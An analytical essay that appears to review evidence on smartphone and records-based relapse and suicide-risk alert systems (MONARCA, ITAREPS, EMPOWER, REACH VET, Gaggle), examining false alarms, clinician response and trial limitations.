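People who use MONARCA, a Danish system for bipolar disorder, rate their own condition on a phone every day. The ratings go to clinicians, who can respond to signs of a coming episode. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*, the protocol for one of the later trials, reports that patients completed 87% to 95% of their ratings.

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that gave phones to 78 patients. One group used them for monitoring and the other only for ordinary calls and messages, so having a phone could not by itself explain a difference between the groups. *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014) had already described the plan for a second trial, MONARCA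 II, which added data the phone collects automatically. The results of that trial appeared in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019).

For a third trial, RADMIS, the team recruited 98 people who had just left a psychiatric hospital and followed them for six months (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones*). The monitored group also had exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) on their phones.

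| Trial | Patients | Length | Depression score with monitoring (95% interval) | Mania score with monitoring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | 6 months | 2.0 points higher (−0.1 to 4.2) | No significant difference |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | 0.6 points higher (−0.8 to 2.0) | 0.3 points lower (−1.1 to 0.6) |
| RADMIS | 98 | 6 months | 0.1 points lower (−2.5 to 2.3) | 1.9 points higher (0.0 to 3.8) |

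Readmission rates in RADMIS were almost the same in both groups (a hazard ratio of 1.05, where 1 means no difference). But with only 98 people in the trial, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 1.91, so monitoring could have nearly halved the rate or nearly doubled it.

The two MONARCA trials raise the possibility that monitoring prolongs depression. The two-point difference in the first trial was not quite significant overall, but it was significant in some subgroups, which also had fewer manic symptoms. In secondary analyses of MONARCA II, monitored patients had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. The pattern is worth taking seriously because it appeared in both trials. Clinicians might, for example, have responded to early signs of mania by stopping an antidepressant, which would explain both the increase in depression and the decrease in mania.

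RADMIS doesn't fit that theory, because its monitored patients were no more depressed than the control group and slightly more manic. The CBT exercises might have offset an effect on depression. The monitored patients in RADMIS also reported less rumination, or dwelling on distress, than the control group, which counts against another theory, that rating a low mood every day keeps a person's attention on it. In both MONARCA II and RADMIS, monitored patients reported less stress. These findings are self-reported, and the patients knew which group they were in.

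*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, a 2026 review, pooled six comparisons with 873 people who had bipolar disorder. With monitoring, depression was 0.08 standard deviations lower (interval −0.31 to 0.15) and mania was 0.16 lower (interval −0.34 to 0.01). On average, monitoring probably doesn't make depression worse, and it may reduce mania a little. There is even less evidence for people who have depression without mania, with only three trials of three different systems.

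Another 2026 trial, SmartBipolar, comes closer to testing the effect of clinician feedback separately. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues assigned 201 patients to three groups. All patients recorded their mood daily. Two groups also had CBT content on their phones, and clinicians gave feedback to only one of those two. After six months, mood was equally unstable with and without these additions (difference 0, interval −0.16 to 0.16).

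That interval is narrow enough to suggest that feedback does little for day-to-day mood swings in people who already attend a specialist clinic. It is weaker evidence about relapse, which was not the main outcome. Because the trial tested a whole package, its negative result can't show which part failed. The warnings may have come too late, clinicians may have done too little about them, or the treatment may not have worked. In the trials of the Czech system, researchers did record whether psychiatrists acted on the alerts.

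### An alert that called for a higher dose

The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia (ITAREPS) began in Prague. Its handout for potential users, *Information Technology aided Relapse Prevention in Schizophrenia*, describes the routine. Every Thursday, a patient and a family member each get a text reminding them to fill in a ten-item questionnaire. They score each early warning sign from 0 (no change or an improvement since last week) to 4 (extreme worsening), then text back the ten numbers.

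If either total exceeded a threshold, the system would email Tom's psychiatrist. The handout calls the threshold an "arbitrary chosen value", so it seems to have been set without weighing missed relapses against false alarms. The scoring measures only change since the previous week, so someone who became ill one week and stayed just as ill would score zero the next.

According to Španiel, Vohlídka and colleagues (2008), in *The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia*, the psychiatrist should raise the patient's antipsychotic dose by 20% within 24 hours of an alert. According to the handout, the psychiatrist should phone the patient first, and should raise the dose again by up to 20% if more alerts follow and the psychiatrist can confirm that the patient is worse. If Tom took 10 mg a day, one alert would raise his dose to 12 mg, a second could raise it to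 as much as 14.4 mg, and a third to as much as 17.3 mg. He would stay on the higher dose until he had gone three weeks without an alert.

In ITAREPS, the first dose increase could follow from the questionnaire alone, and only later increases required confirmation that the patient was worse. This is close to the case in which an alert leads directly to a prescription, where a false alarm does the most harm.

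Early results looked very promising. Španiel and colleagues followed 73 patients for an average of 13 months and compared their hospital admissions with those in an equally long period before they joined. Admissions fell by 77%, from 60 to 14. Among the 25 patients who, together with a relative, sent at least 70% of the expected texts, admissions fell from 25 to none.

But psychiatrists are likely to enrol people who have recently been very ill, and many of them would have had a better year anyway. Španiel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and could not adjust for a risk that declines over time. They also had no record of what psychiatrists did after each alert, so even a real improvement might not have been caused by the extra medication.

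The benefit did not appear in randomised trials. *Effectiveness of the information technology-aided program of relapse prevention in schizophrenia (ITAREPS)*, published in 2012, compared 75 relapse-prone patients in the programme with 71 relapse-prone controls. After a year, the two groups were equally likely to have stayed out of hospital. *Psychiatrist's adherence* (2015) describes a second, 18-month trial with 74 patients in the programme and 72 controls. The hazard ratio for admission was 1.21, slightly in favour of the controls, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.61.

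### Why psychiatrists left alerts unanswered

In the 2012 trial, psychiatrists did not raise the dose after 61% of the alerts that called for it. Psychiatrists in the 2015 trial also often departed from the protocol. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but psychiatrists might also have judged that the patient was well, worried about side effects, or doubted that a fixed 20% increase was appropriate.

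The number of alerts is unlikely to be the cause. The 73 patients in the 2008 study came from 25 clinics, about three per clinic. If the trials were similar, few psychiatrists would have received more than an occasional alert. They could still have learned to discount alerts after a few false alarms, since that takes far fewer alerts than habituation does.

*Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis* (Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2020) offers the only explanation on record, attributing the low compliance largely to psychiatrists disagreeing with the recommended dose increases. This account is second-hand and comes from the team that designed a rival system, but it is plausible. Suppose one alert in ten is correct and a higher dose prevents half of the relapses that it comes in time for. Of 20 increases, one would prevent a relapse, one would fail to prevent a relapse, and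 18 would cause extra sedation and weight gain in people who were not about to relapse. A psychiatrist who phones the patient, finds him well and waits for the next set of answers has not obviously made a mistake.

The 61% figure alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a fuller analysis could. If fatigue was the cause, each psychiatrist would have responded less often as false alarms accumulated. If it was concern about side effects, there would have been fewer dose increases for patients already on high doses. If it was doubt about the protocol, some psychiatrists would have followed it nearly always and others hardly ever, much as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study tended to respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

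In the 2012 trial, patients whose psychiatrists dismissed alerts were about 11 times more likely than other patients to go into hospital. If the psychiatrists had been dismissing the right alerts, these patients should have been less likely to be admitted. The interval around the estimate of 11 is 1.4 to 80, so it must rest on very few admissions, but it doesn't suggest that psychiatrists were good at spotting false alarms.

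The researchers went further and concluded that the programme works when psychiatrists follow it. The 25 patients whose psychiatrists complied had an 89% lower risk of admission than the 70 who had no such intervention. At that rate, treating four patients this way would prevent one admission.

This comparison is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because people were randomly assigned to the programme but not to having their dose raised by their psychiatrist. The two groups add up to 95 people, 20 more than the programme enrolled, so the group of 70 must also include people from the control group. The researchers also chose this comparison after the planned one had failed.

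Patients with many alerts also had more chances to be counted as untreated. If compliance meant raising the dose after every alert, and psychiatrists did so after a random 39% of alerts, a patient with one alert would have a 39% chance of being counted as compliant, and a patient with three alerts would have a 6% chance. The sickest patients would then be concentrated in the non-compliant group, which would have more admissions even if the extra medication did nothing. The 2015 trial has the same problem. Each additional unanswered alert was associated with a 38% higher risk of admission, but people who are becoming ill have more alerts of every kind, including unanswered ones.

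The groups also differ in cooperation. It is easier to adjust the medication of someone who answers the phone, takes the tablets and has a relative keeping watch, and such a person may be at lower risk whatever the dose. The 25 cooperative pairs in the 2008 study, who had no admissions, could be an example.

After each alert, a computer could randomly assign the patient to either a higher dose and a call or a call alone, which would show whether the higher dose helps. Psychiatrists would need the right to refuse the assignment, but the researchers would still compare all patients according to the response they were assigned.

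The ITAREPS trials may have been too small to detect a benefit from early medication. If alerts came before 61% of relapses (the median in Eisner and colleagues' review), psychiatrists acted on 39% of those alerts, and a higher dose then prevented half of those relapses, relapses would fall by 12%. If psychiatrists acted on every alert, the reduction would be about 30%. Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues' *Digital smartphone intervention to recognise and manage early warning signs in schizophrenia* estimates that a trial would need 500 people to detect a 30% reduction in relapse, but each ITAREPS trial had 146.

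*Psychiatrist's adherence* blames the failure mainly on psychiatrists and patients who did not follow the programme, and proposes combining the alerts with visits from a nurse. The proposal is sensible, but the paper understates the system's part in the failure. An alert system's benefit to a service depends on how the service's psychiatrists respond, and if they act on 39% of alerts, the predicted benefit shrinks in proportion.

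### EMPOWER and the clinician in between

EMPOWER, a phone app for people with schizophrenia and related disorders, puts a clinician between the software and the care team. Everyone in its trial had relapsed within the previous two years. A peer support worker helped each participant set up the app, enter up to three of their own early warning signs, and keep using the app, with contact about every two weeks.

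Each day the app asked 22 questions on topics including mood, anxiety, voices and fear of relapse, and it asked follow-up questions if an answer was high. The first four weeks served as a personal baseline. People who relapsed or had a very stressful month during that time could start it again. This protects against an unrepresentative baseline, which can cause false alarms in a control chart.

After that, a large enough change from the baseline triggered a "check-in prompt". Suppose Tom's answers about suspicion and anxiety rise on a Tuesday. The software emails the trial team, and by Wednesday a mental health nurse or psychologist has looked at his charts and contacted him. He may explain that builders are working next door and he hasn't slept. If he says instead that he has stopped his tablets because the neighbours are listening, the clinician can inform his care coordinator, who decides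 what to do. The protocol by Gumley and colleagues did not require the care team to respond in a particular way or by a deadline.

The app also sent Tom a short self-management message matched to his answers whenever he completed the questionnaire, so small changes got a response without taking up anyone's time. The designers talked about the "ebb and flow" of wellbeing rather than about risk, to avoid making people more afraid of relapse.

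*The EMPOWER blended digital intervention for relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomised eight community mental health services, six in Glasgow and two in Melbourne. Of the 73 patients, 42 were in services that offered EMPOWER and 31 in services that continued as usual. The 33 people who completed the baseline used the app for an average of 31.5 weeks, on four or five days a week.

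In their later report, Gumley and colleagues state that fewer people relapsed with EMPOWER, and that those who did went longer before relapsing. An expert panel that did not know who had the app decided which episodes counted as relapses. A 2013 Cochrane review that Gumley and colleagues cite also found fewer relapses. It pooled 15 trials of teaching people to recognise and act on early warning signs, and the risk of relapse was 47% lower. However, the trials were of poor quality, and the review found no difference in the time to relapse.

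EMPOWER's result calls for caution for two reasons besides its size. After a year, the researchers had relapse data for 30 of the 31 people in usual care but only 32 of the 42 with EMPOWER. If several of the missing ten relapsed, much of the difference could disappear. The definition of relapse also required a response from services, such as more medication or extra home visits. Someone who got worse and recovered with help from the trial's own staff might never have met that definition. That could be a genuine success or an unrecorded relapse.

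### Fear, harm and silence

After a year of daily questions about relapse, people given EMPOWER were less afraid of relapse than those in usual care, by 7.5 points on a questionnaire, or about half a standard deviation. (The published 95% interval is −14.45 to 0.60, but the upper end is probably −0.60, since only then is the estimate in the middle.) Gumley and colleagues take the lower fear as a sign that monitoring did not make people more watchful or anxious about their illness.

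The EMPOWER finding may apply only to the people who stayed in the trial. Gumley and colleagues link the higher dropout in the EMPOWER group to the burden and adverse effects of monitoring. If the people whom the app frightened dropped out, those who remained would seem calmer than the group that started.

The team recorded 13 adverse events related to the app, affecting 11 people, or about a quarter of those who had it installed. One was serious, a hospital admission partly due to the person feeling overwhelmed when the app was set up, before the software could have sent any alert. The researchers attributed none of the adverse events to the algorithm that compares answers with the baseline. Counting only false alarms would have missed some of the harm, because monitoring can be distressing even without an alert.

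Patients used the app almost daily but shared little of what they recorded. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (often), they rated sharing with their keyworker between 2.0 and 2.5, and sharing with family below 2. The researchers had expected the app to help patients and clinicians make decisions together, but reported that it did not. Staff turnover was high, so a patient might have had to explain the app to a new coordinator every few months.

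Care teams can also ignore a warning plan they helped write. The protocol by Gumley and colleagues describes a British trial of joint crisis plans, in which patients and staff agreed in advance what to do if the patient became ill. In a crisis, staff did not consult the plans and followed their usual practice. Those teams had not been flooded with alerts, so the problem seen in ITAREPS may be older and broader than alarm fatigue.

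### Triage as a second test

In medicine, triage means sorting cases by urgency. In EMPOWER it works as a second test, which the clinician gives only to people whom the software has flagged. Take again a call that detects 80% of coming relapses and wrongly raises concern about 10% of well patients. In 1,000 four-week windows with 40 relapses, and at half an hour per call, it would change the results of the low-threshold System A and the high-threshold System B like this:

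| | System A alone | System A, then a call | System B alone | System B, then a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relapses passed on to the psychiatrist** | 28 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| **False alarms passed on** | 336 | 34 | 48 | 5 |
| **PPV** | 7.7% | 40% | 25% | 73% |
| **Hours of calls** | 0 | 182 | 0 | 32 |

System A with a call passes on more relapses and fewer false alarms than System B without one. A service that can make the calls can therefore use a sensitive system that psychiatrists will also trust.

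System A with a call would find about ten more relapses than System B with a call, but would take 150 more hours of work, or about 16 hours for each additional relapse found. That time is well spent if it prevents a long hospital stay, but much less so if treatment prevents only one relapse in four, because preventing each relapse would then take more than 60 hours. A nurse with 30 patients would spend about 71 hours a year on calls with System A, and would pass on about 22 cases instead of 142.

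Triage moves the false alarms to the person who makes the calls, and 12 of every 13 alerts she checks are still false. Manzey and colleagues' experiments suggest that she may stop checking them if she is short of time, so a nurse whose main job is triage is a safer choice than a care coordinator who fits the calls in between appointments. The EMPOWER protocol cites a trial by Komatsu and colleagues, part of the ITAREPS research, in which compliance improved when mental health nurses screened the alerts. EMPOWER's triage staff belonged to the research team, so its trial can't show how well an ordinary clinic would manage. Mental health services were worried about extra workload before the trial began.

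EMPOWER may still be good value for money. Gumley and colleagues estimate that it cost £3,089 for each extra year of life in full health, far below the £20,000 threshold used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. They put the probability that it is good value at 70%. These estimates come from a small trial with gaps in its cost data. They cover the app, the peer support and the triage together, and nobody yet knows which of the three is responsible for any benefit.

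In the example, the call also misses about 6 of the 28 relapses that System A caught. After a reassuring call, both Tom and the nurse may relax. That would be reasonable if the call's errors are unrelated to the software's, because Tom's risk would fall to about 1.8%, less than half the base rate.

But the errors of EMPOWER's software and the call could well be related, because both rely on what Tom reports, and a person who is afraid of going back into hospital has a reason to play down symptoms. Gumley and colleagues describe patients who avoid contacting their care coordinator because of this fear. If the call detected only 40% of coming relapses among people with alerts, it would dismiss 17 of the 28 and pass on 11, fewer than System B finds without a call. A relative's view would help, as in ITAREPS, and so would data that don't depend on Tom's account, such as his sleep.

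A service could also let a reassuring call cancel the message to the psychiatrist but not the next check, so that if Tom's answers are still unusual three days later, the nurse calls again or visits. EMPOWER's staff aimed to respond within 24 hours or by the next working day, so a prompt on a Friday evening could wait until Monday. That delay hardly matters for a relapse that builds over weeks, but someone like Nora, who could become manic over a weekend, might relapse before anyone responds.

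## Crisis and suicide-risk alerts drawn from health records

EMPOWER and ITAREPS could warn of a relapse only if patients kept answering questions. Some mental health services instead run a model on records they already hold, such as diagnoses, admissions, missed appointments and phone calls. Patients don't have to do anything, so the service can rank its whole caseload by risk and give staff only as many names as they have time for. Clinicians in Birmingham found most of the names on such a list useful, but nobody has tested whether the list prevents crises. In the United States, a similar programme for veterans at risk of suicide may have reduced suicide attempts but has had no measurable effect on deaths.

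### Choosing the number of alerts first

A service that sets an alert threshold finds out afterwards how many alerts it will get. With a ranked list it can choose the number first, and the threshold is then whatever score the last person on the list happens to have. A team with time to review 25 patients a fortnight reviews the top 25, whether the 25th has a 15% risk of a crisis or a 3% risk. (Phone data could produce a ranked list too, but only of the patients who wear the watch or answer the prompts.)

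A cap protects staff from surges like the one in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, but if crises double in winter, the list still has 25 names and leaves out more of the patients who are about to become ill. In a quiet month, it may include people whose risk is too low to justify a call. A minimum score would keep those people off the list, but reaching more patients in winter would require more staff time.

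### The Birmingham crisis model

*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built from the records of 17,122 patients at Birmingham and Solihull's mental health trust. Every week, the model estimates each patient's risk of a crisis in the next 28 days. A crisis begins when a patient needs urgent care, such as an emergency assessment or a hospital admission, after at least a week without it. The study left out people with fewer than two recorded crises, so the model predicts relapse rather than a first crisis.

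Garriga and colleagues trained the model on data up to the end of 2017 and tested it on data from July to November 2018. The AUROC was 0.797, and sensitivity was 58% at a specificity of 85%. On average, 4% of four-week windows contained a crisis, so 1,000 windows would contain 40. The model would flag 23 of them and raise 144 false alarms, for a PPV of about 14%. A team with 500 patients would have about 84 names to review at that threshold, which makes a cap of 25 attractive.

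Much of this accuracy comes from two simple facts, the patient's diagnosis and the time since their last crisis. A model that used only these had an AUROC of 0.746. The full model's advantage was larger on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.159, compared with 0.092), which is more relevant to a short list because it depends heavily on the highest-ranked patients.

The model's data on patients come only from their contact with services. An unplanned contact raises a patient's score for about two weeks, and a missed appointment raises it for about 16 weeks. A crisis raises the score for about 29 weeks and lowers it after that, so if Nora's last crisis was eight months ago, it would now lower her score. Her week of short nights would not affect her score unless it led her to phone the clinic or miss an appointment. Among patients with no new records for a year or more, the AUROC was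 only 0.617.

### Useful to clinicians, untested for patients

From November 2018 to May 2019, four community teams with 60 clinicians, mostly nurses, received a list of their 25 highest-risk patients every two weeks. They recorded what they would do about 935 of the predictions:

| Response | Predictions |
|---|---|
| No action, because the team was already managing the risk | 613 (66%) |
| No action, because someone had contacted the patient in the last week | 144 (15%) |
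| See the patient in person | 71 (8%) |
| Phone the patient | 43 (5%) |
| No action, because the team disagreed with the prediction | 65 (7%) |

A list of 25 names led to about three new contacts. This isn't surprising, since the model works from what clinicians have already written down. The teams also rated 38% of the patients as low risk, though they rarely recorded outright disagreement.

A week later, the clinicians said whether each prediction had helped. Garriga and colleagues report that predictions were useful in 64% of cases, but this is a percentage of answers, and clinicians could give more than one answer per patient. Clinicians ticked "not useful" on 340 of 856 forms (40%), so probably closer to 60% of predictions were useful. One team rated 71% of its predictions not useful, compared with less than 30% for the other three teams. Garriga and colleagues could not explain the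 difference.

A prediction can be useful without changing what happens to the patient. The most common benefit was help managing caseload priorities, which could include confirming priorities the nurse already had. In 19% of answers, clinicians said the information helped in "trying to prevent a crisis", but nobody knows how many of those crises would have happened without it.

Garriga and colleagues explain that they could not observe this because clinicians would have had to ignore the predictions, which would have been ethically and legally unacceptable. That is a good reason not to ask a nurse to ignore a patient's name she has seen on the list, but it doesn't rule out a trial that randomly assigns some teams to receive the list and others to work without it, as every team did before the model existed.

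Later research has not filled this gap. *Individualized post-crisis monitoring of psychiatric patients* tests another method on past records from 162 patients of the same trust. Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*, describe a similar 28-day ranking based on records from six NHS trusts. Neither study tested whether patients do better when its method is used.

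### The dispute over predicting suicide

Suicide is far rarer than a mental health crisis, so models that predict it have a far lower positive predictive value (PPV). Belsher and colleagues, in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but their PPV for suicide deaths was usually 1% or less. They concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

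Better software can't do much about false alarms because suicide is rare. Among patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), about 2.85 in 100,000 die by suicide in a month. At that rate, a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than any existing model, would still give about 390 false alarms for each correct alert. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports a similar problem even in a high-risk group. When a recent AI model flagged the 5% at highest predicted risk among veterans who had just left a psychiatric hospital, its PPV for suicide within 30 days was only 0.4%.

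Defenders of the models reply that a low PPV can be acceptable if the help that follows an alert is cheap and safe. Doctors already act on low probabilities in other areas of medicine. US guidelines, for example, have recommended the drug tamoxifen for women with a five-year breast cancer risk above 3%. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that critics focus too much on PPV and that the right threshold depends on the clinical context.

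Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how low the PPV could go. They compared two responses to an alert, both of which follow a $76 assessment:

| Response | Cost per person | Reduction in suicide attempts | Minimum PPV for attempts | Minimum PPV for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
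| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

At the minimum PPV for calls, a service would assess and phone about 8,400 people to prevent about 11 suicide attempts, one of which would have been fatal. This would cost about $1.4 million, minus any savings from not having to treat those attempts. Ross and colleagues consider this good value because they accept a cost of up to $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. A health system with a lower limit would need a higher PPV.

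Some existing models pass this test. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of mental health patients with risk scores in the top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

The calculation depends on its assumptions about the response to an alert. Ross and colleagues took the 99% uptake of follow-up calls from a trial in military personnel who had already had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. People whom a computer picks out of a primary care list may be less willing to take the calls. The calculation also leaves out the distress of being wrongly flagged and the possibility that clinicians stop responding after hundreds of false alarms.

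*Suicide prediction models* (2019) takes a middle position. It agrees that developers should judge models by net benefit rather than PPV, but finds that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good. It adds that nobody can yet calculate the net benefit of better tools, because there is too little evidence on how well preventive treatments work.

The defenders are right that a PPV of 0.3% could justify a friendly phone call, but never detention, since a service would detain more than 300 people for each one who would have died. A clinician who sees "high risk" is more likely to overreact than one who sees "1.4%", so the developers of OxMIS, a calculator for people with severe mental illness, removed the high and low categories from its online version. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* reports that, with a cut-off of 1%, OxMIS identified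 55% of the people who died by suicide within a year, but only 2% of those above the cut-off died by suicide.

Official guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians not to use risk assessments to predict suicide, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*.

### REACH VET: flagging one patient in a thousand

The VA began using its suicide model nationally in 2017, in a programme called REACH VET. Each month, the software scores every patient and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and considers extra help, such as a safety plan for a crisis.

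Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. On average, the model flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients each month:

| Event within 30 days | All patients | Flagged patients | PPV | Share of events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 98.1% |
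| Suicide or attempt | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

Even a model that flagged everyone who would die would have a PPV of only 2.9%, because the cap would require it to fill the other 6,097 places with people who would survive. PPV also depends on the prediction window. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that 0.28% of newly flagged patients died by suicide within six months, above both of Ross and colleagues' minimums for deaths.

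If false alarms alone wore people down, clinicians should have stopped responding to REACH VET. They did the opposite. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, gives these figures:

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the alert | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts that reached the patient | 74% | 71% | 89% |

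The cap probably helped, since the average facility had only about 45 names a month. Each facility also had a coordinator to follow up on them, and the VA tracked whether staff completed each step. Clinicians also may not have considered the alerts false, because many flagged patients clearly needed more care even if they were not about to die. But these figures count completed tasks. A clinician tired of the alerts can still fill in the form, so the figures don't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the patient's care.

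People at their highest risk tend to improve anyway, so McCarthy and colleagues had to account for this when estimating the programme's effect. They measured how flagged patients changed from the six months before they were flagged to the six months after, and subtracted the change among patients who had just missed the cut-off. They then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, when the programme did not exist.

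By this measure, REACH VET reduced the probability of a recorded suicide attempt by 5 percentage points. Flagged patients also had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The finding on attempts is encouraging but not very secure, because adjusting for age and sex alone raised the estimated reduction from 2 points to 5. The VA also did not assign patients to the program at random.

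There is no sign of an effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. The hazard ratio for suicide was 1.25 after one year (interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 after two (0.68 to 1.24). To detect a 10% reduction over one year, they would have needed about 1.4 million patients, but had fewer than 270,000 observations. Even if the programme had prevented every suicide among flagged patients in the month after each list, the VA's overall suicide rate would have fallen by about 2%, which would be hard to see.

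Because places on the list are limited, any factor that raises one group's scores pushes other people off it. The original model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" and left out military sexual trauma, which far more women than men report, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Version 2.0, in use since June 2025, includes sexual trauma and partner violence. It uses 650 predictors, up from 61, and concentrates risk better among the patients it flags, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The evidence on attempts and deaths comes from the first version.

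A cap on one tool's alerts doesn't limit the total number clinicians receive. GovExec (2025) reports that the VA's 2024 inventory listed three other AI projects for identifying veterans at high risk of suicide. If each had its own list, clinicians could have several times the work that any one cap allows.

### Pop-ups and passive alerts

A service must also decide whether an alert should interrupt the clinician. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When patients checked in, a model estimated their risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. It flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), all with an estimated risk of at least 2%.

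A computer randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two designs. The interruptive design opened an alert window on the clinician's screen and showed a note about the patient's elevated risk in the side panel. The passive design showed only the note. Walsh and colleagues also checked how often clinicians had assessed similar patients a year earlier, before there were any alerts.

| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert | No alert, a year earlier |
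|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not measured |
| Clinician recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The main result, 42% for interruptive alerts against 4% for passive ones, measures how often clinicians responded to the alert by saying they would assess the patient. Only about half of those who said so after an interruptive alert recorded an assessment. Some of the others may have assessed the patient without recording it, and some may have clicked the button just to close the window. Still, the 22% rate of recorded assessments after interruptive alerts is much higher than 4%, and passive alerts did no better than no alerts. A service that uses passive alerts to avoid interrupting its staff may get hardly any response.

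Walsh and colleagues found no recorded suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in the 30 days after any of these visits, so on the recorded data all 596 alerts were false alarms. The model's average estimated risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 20 attempts. The assessments can't explain the difference, because clinicians hardly ever made one after a passive alert. Either the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics or the hospital's records missed attempts.

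A patient's denial of suicidal thoughts is also weak reassurance. In McCarthy's VA figures, 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative for such thoughts on a standard questionnaire.

### Why six months is too short

The trial can't show whether clinicians would keep responding to interruptive alerts. Over six months, the 71 clinicians saw an average of about four of these alerts each, or one every six weeks, which left hardly any chance for alarm fatigue to develop. Prescribers may see about four medication warnings in a day, and they override most of them.

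The alerts were also new. Neurologists had helped to design them, and the research team had promoted them through seminars, emails and a video. Clinicians could respond less often once the publicity stopped and they had asked 20 or 30 patients about suicide without finding anyone at risk. Doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial declined over 36 weeks, which is longer than the whole Vanderbilt trial.

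Other clinics could respond differently too. The reminder may help a neurologist who seldom asks about suicide, but a psychiatric nurse who asks at every visit would learn nothing from it. If a hospital extended the alerts to every department, clinicians would also have to divide their attention between them and the other pop-ups on their screens.

A longer trial could measure alarm fatigue directly by comparing each clinician's response to the first, tenth and fiftieth alert. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a study of a suicide-risk model in three large health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site begins with usual care and switches to the new system at a randomly chosen time. By the end, some sites have used the alerts for much longer than others, so researchers could also check whether clinicians at those sites respond less often.

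## Distress alerts in schools and consumer chatbots

The Vanderbilt alerts went to doctors who had helped to design them. Schools and chatbot companies now send AI alerts about a person's state of mind to school principals, parents and friends, most of whom have no clinical training. These systems look for present distress, such as talk of suicide, in what people write or search for, and don't try to predict relapse. But they send alerts on a large scale, and nearly everyone they monitor is in no danger.

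### Scanning pupils' accounts

Gaggle, an American company, scans pupils' school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The software can read emails, documents and calendar entries, according to the AI Incident Database. The company says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to a school. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, allege in a lawsuit that outside contractors do this checking.

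In the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained figures showing that Gaggle alerted the Lawrence school district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for the words "mental health" in a friend's college essay that the student was editing. It also wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's pictures and deleted them from students' accounts. Students who had kept copies could show that the alert was wrong, and the district later adjusted the settings.

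If a third or more of the alerts were worth having, their PPV was higher than System B's 25%. But the company's reviewers should already have removed many false alarms, and an alert that wasn't labeled a "non-issue" didn't necessarily involve danger. Officials say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If it detected 50 in those ten months, about 4% of the alerts concerned an imminent threat, though nobody knows how many threats it missed.

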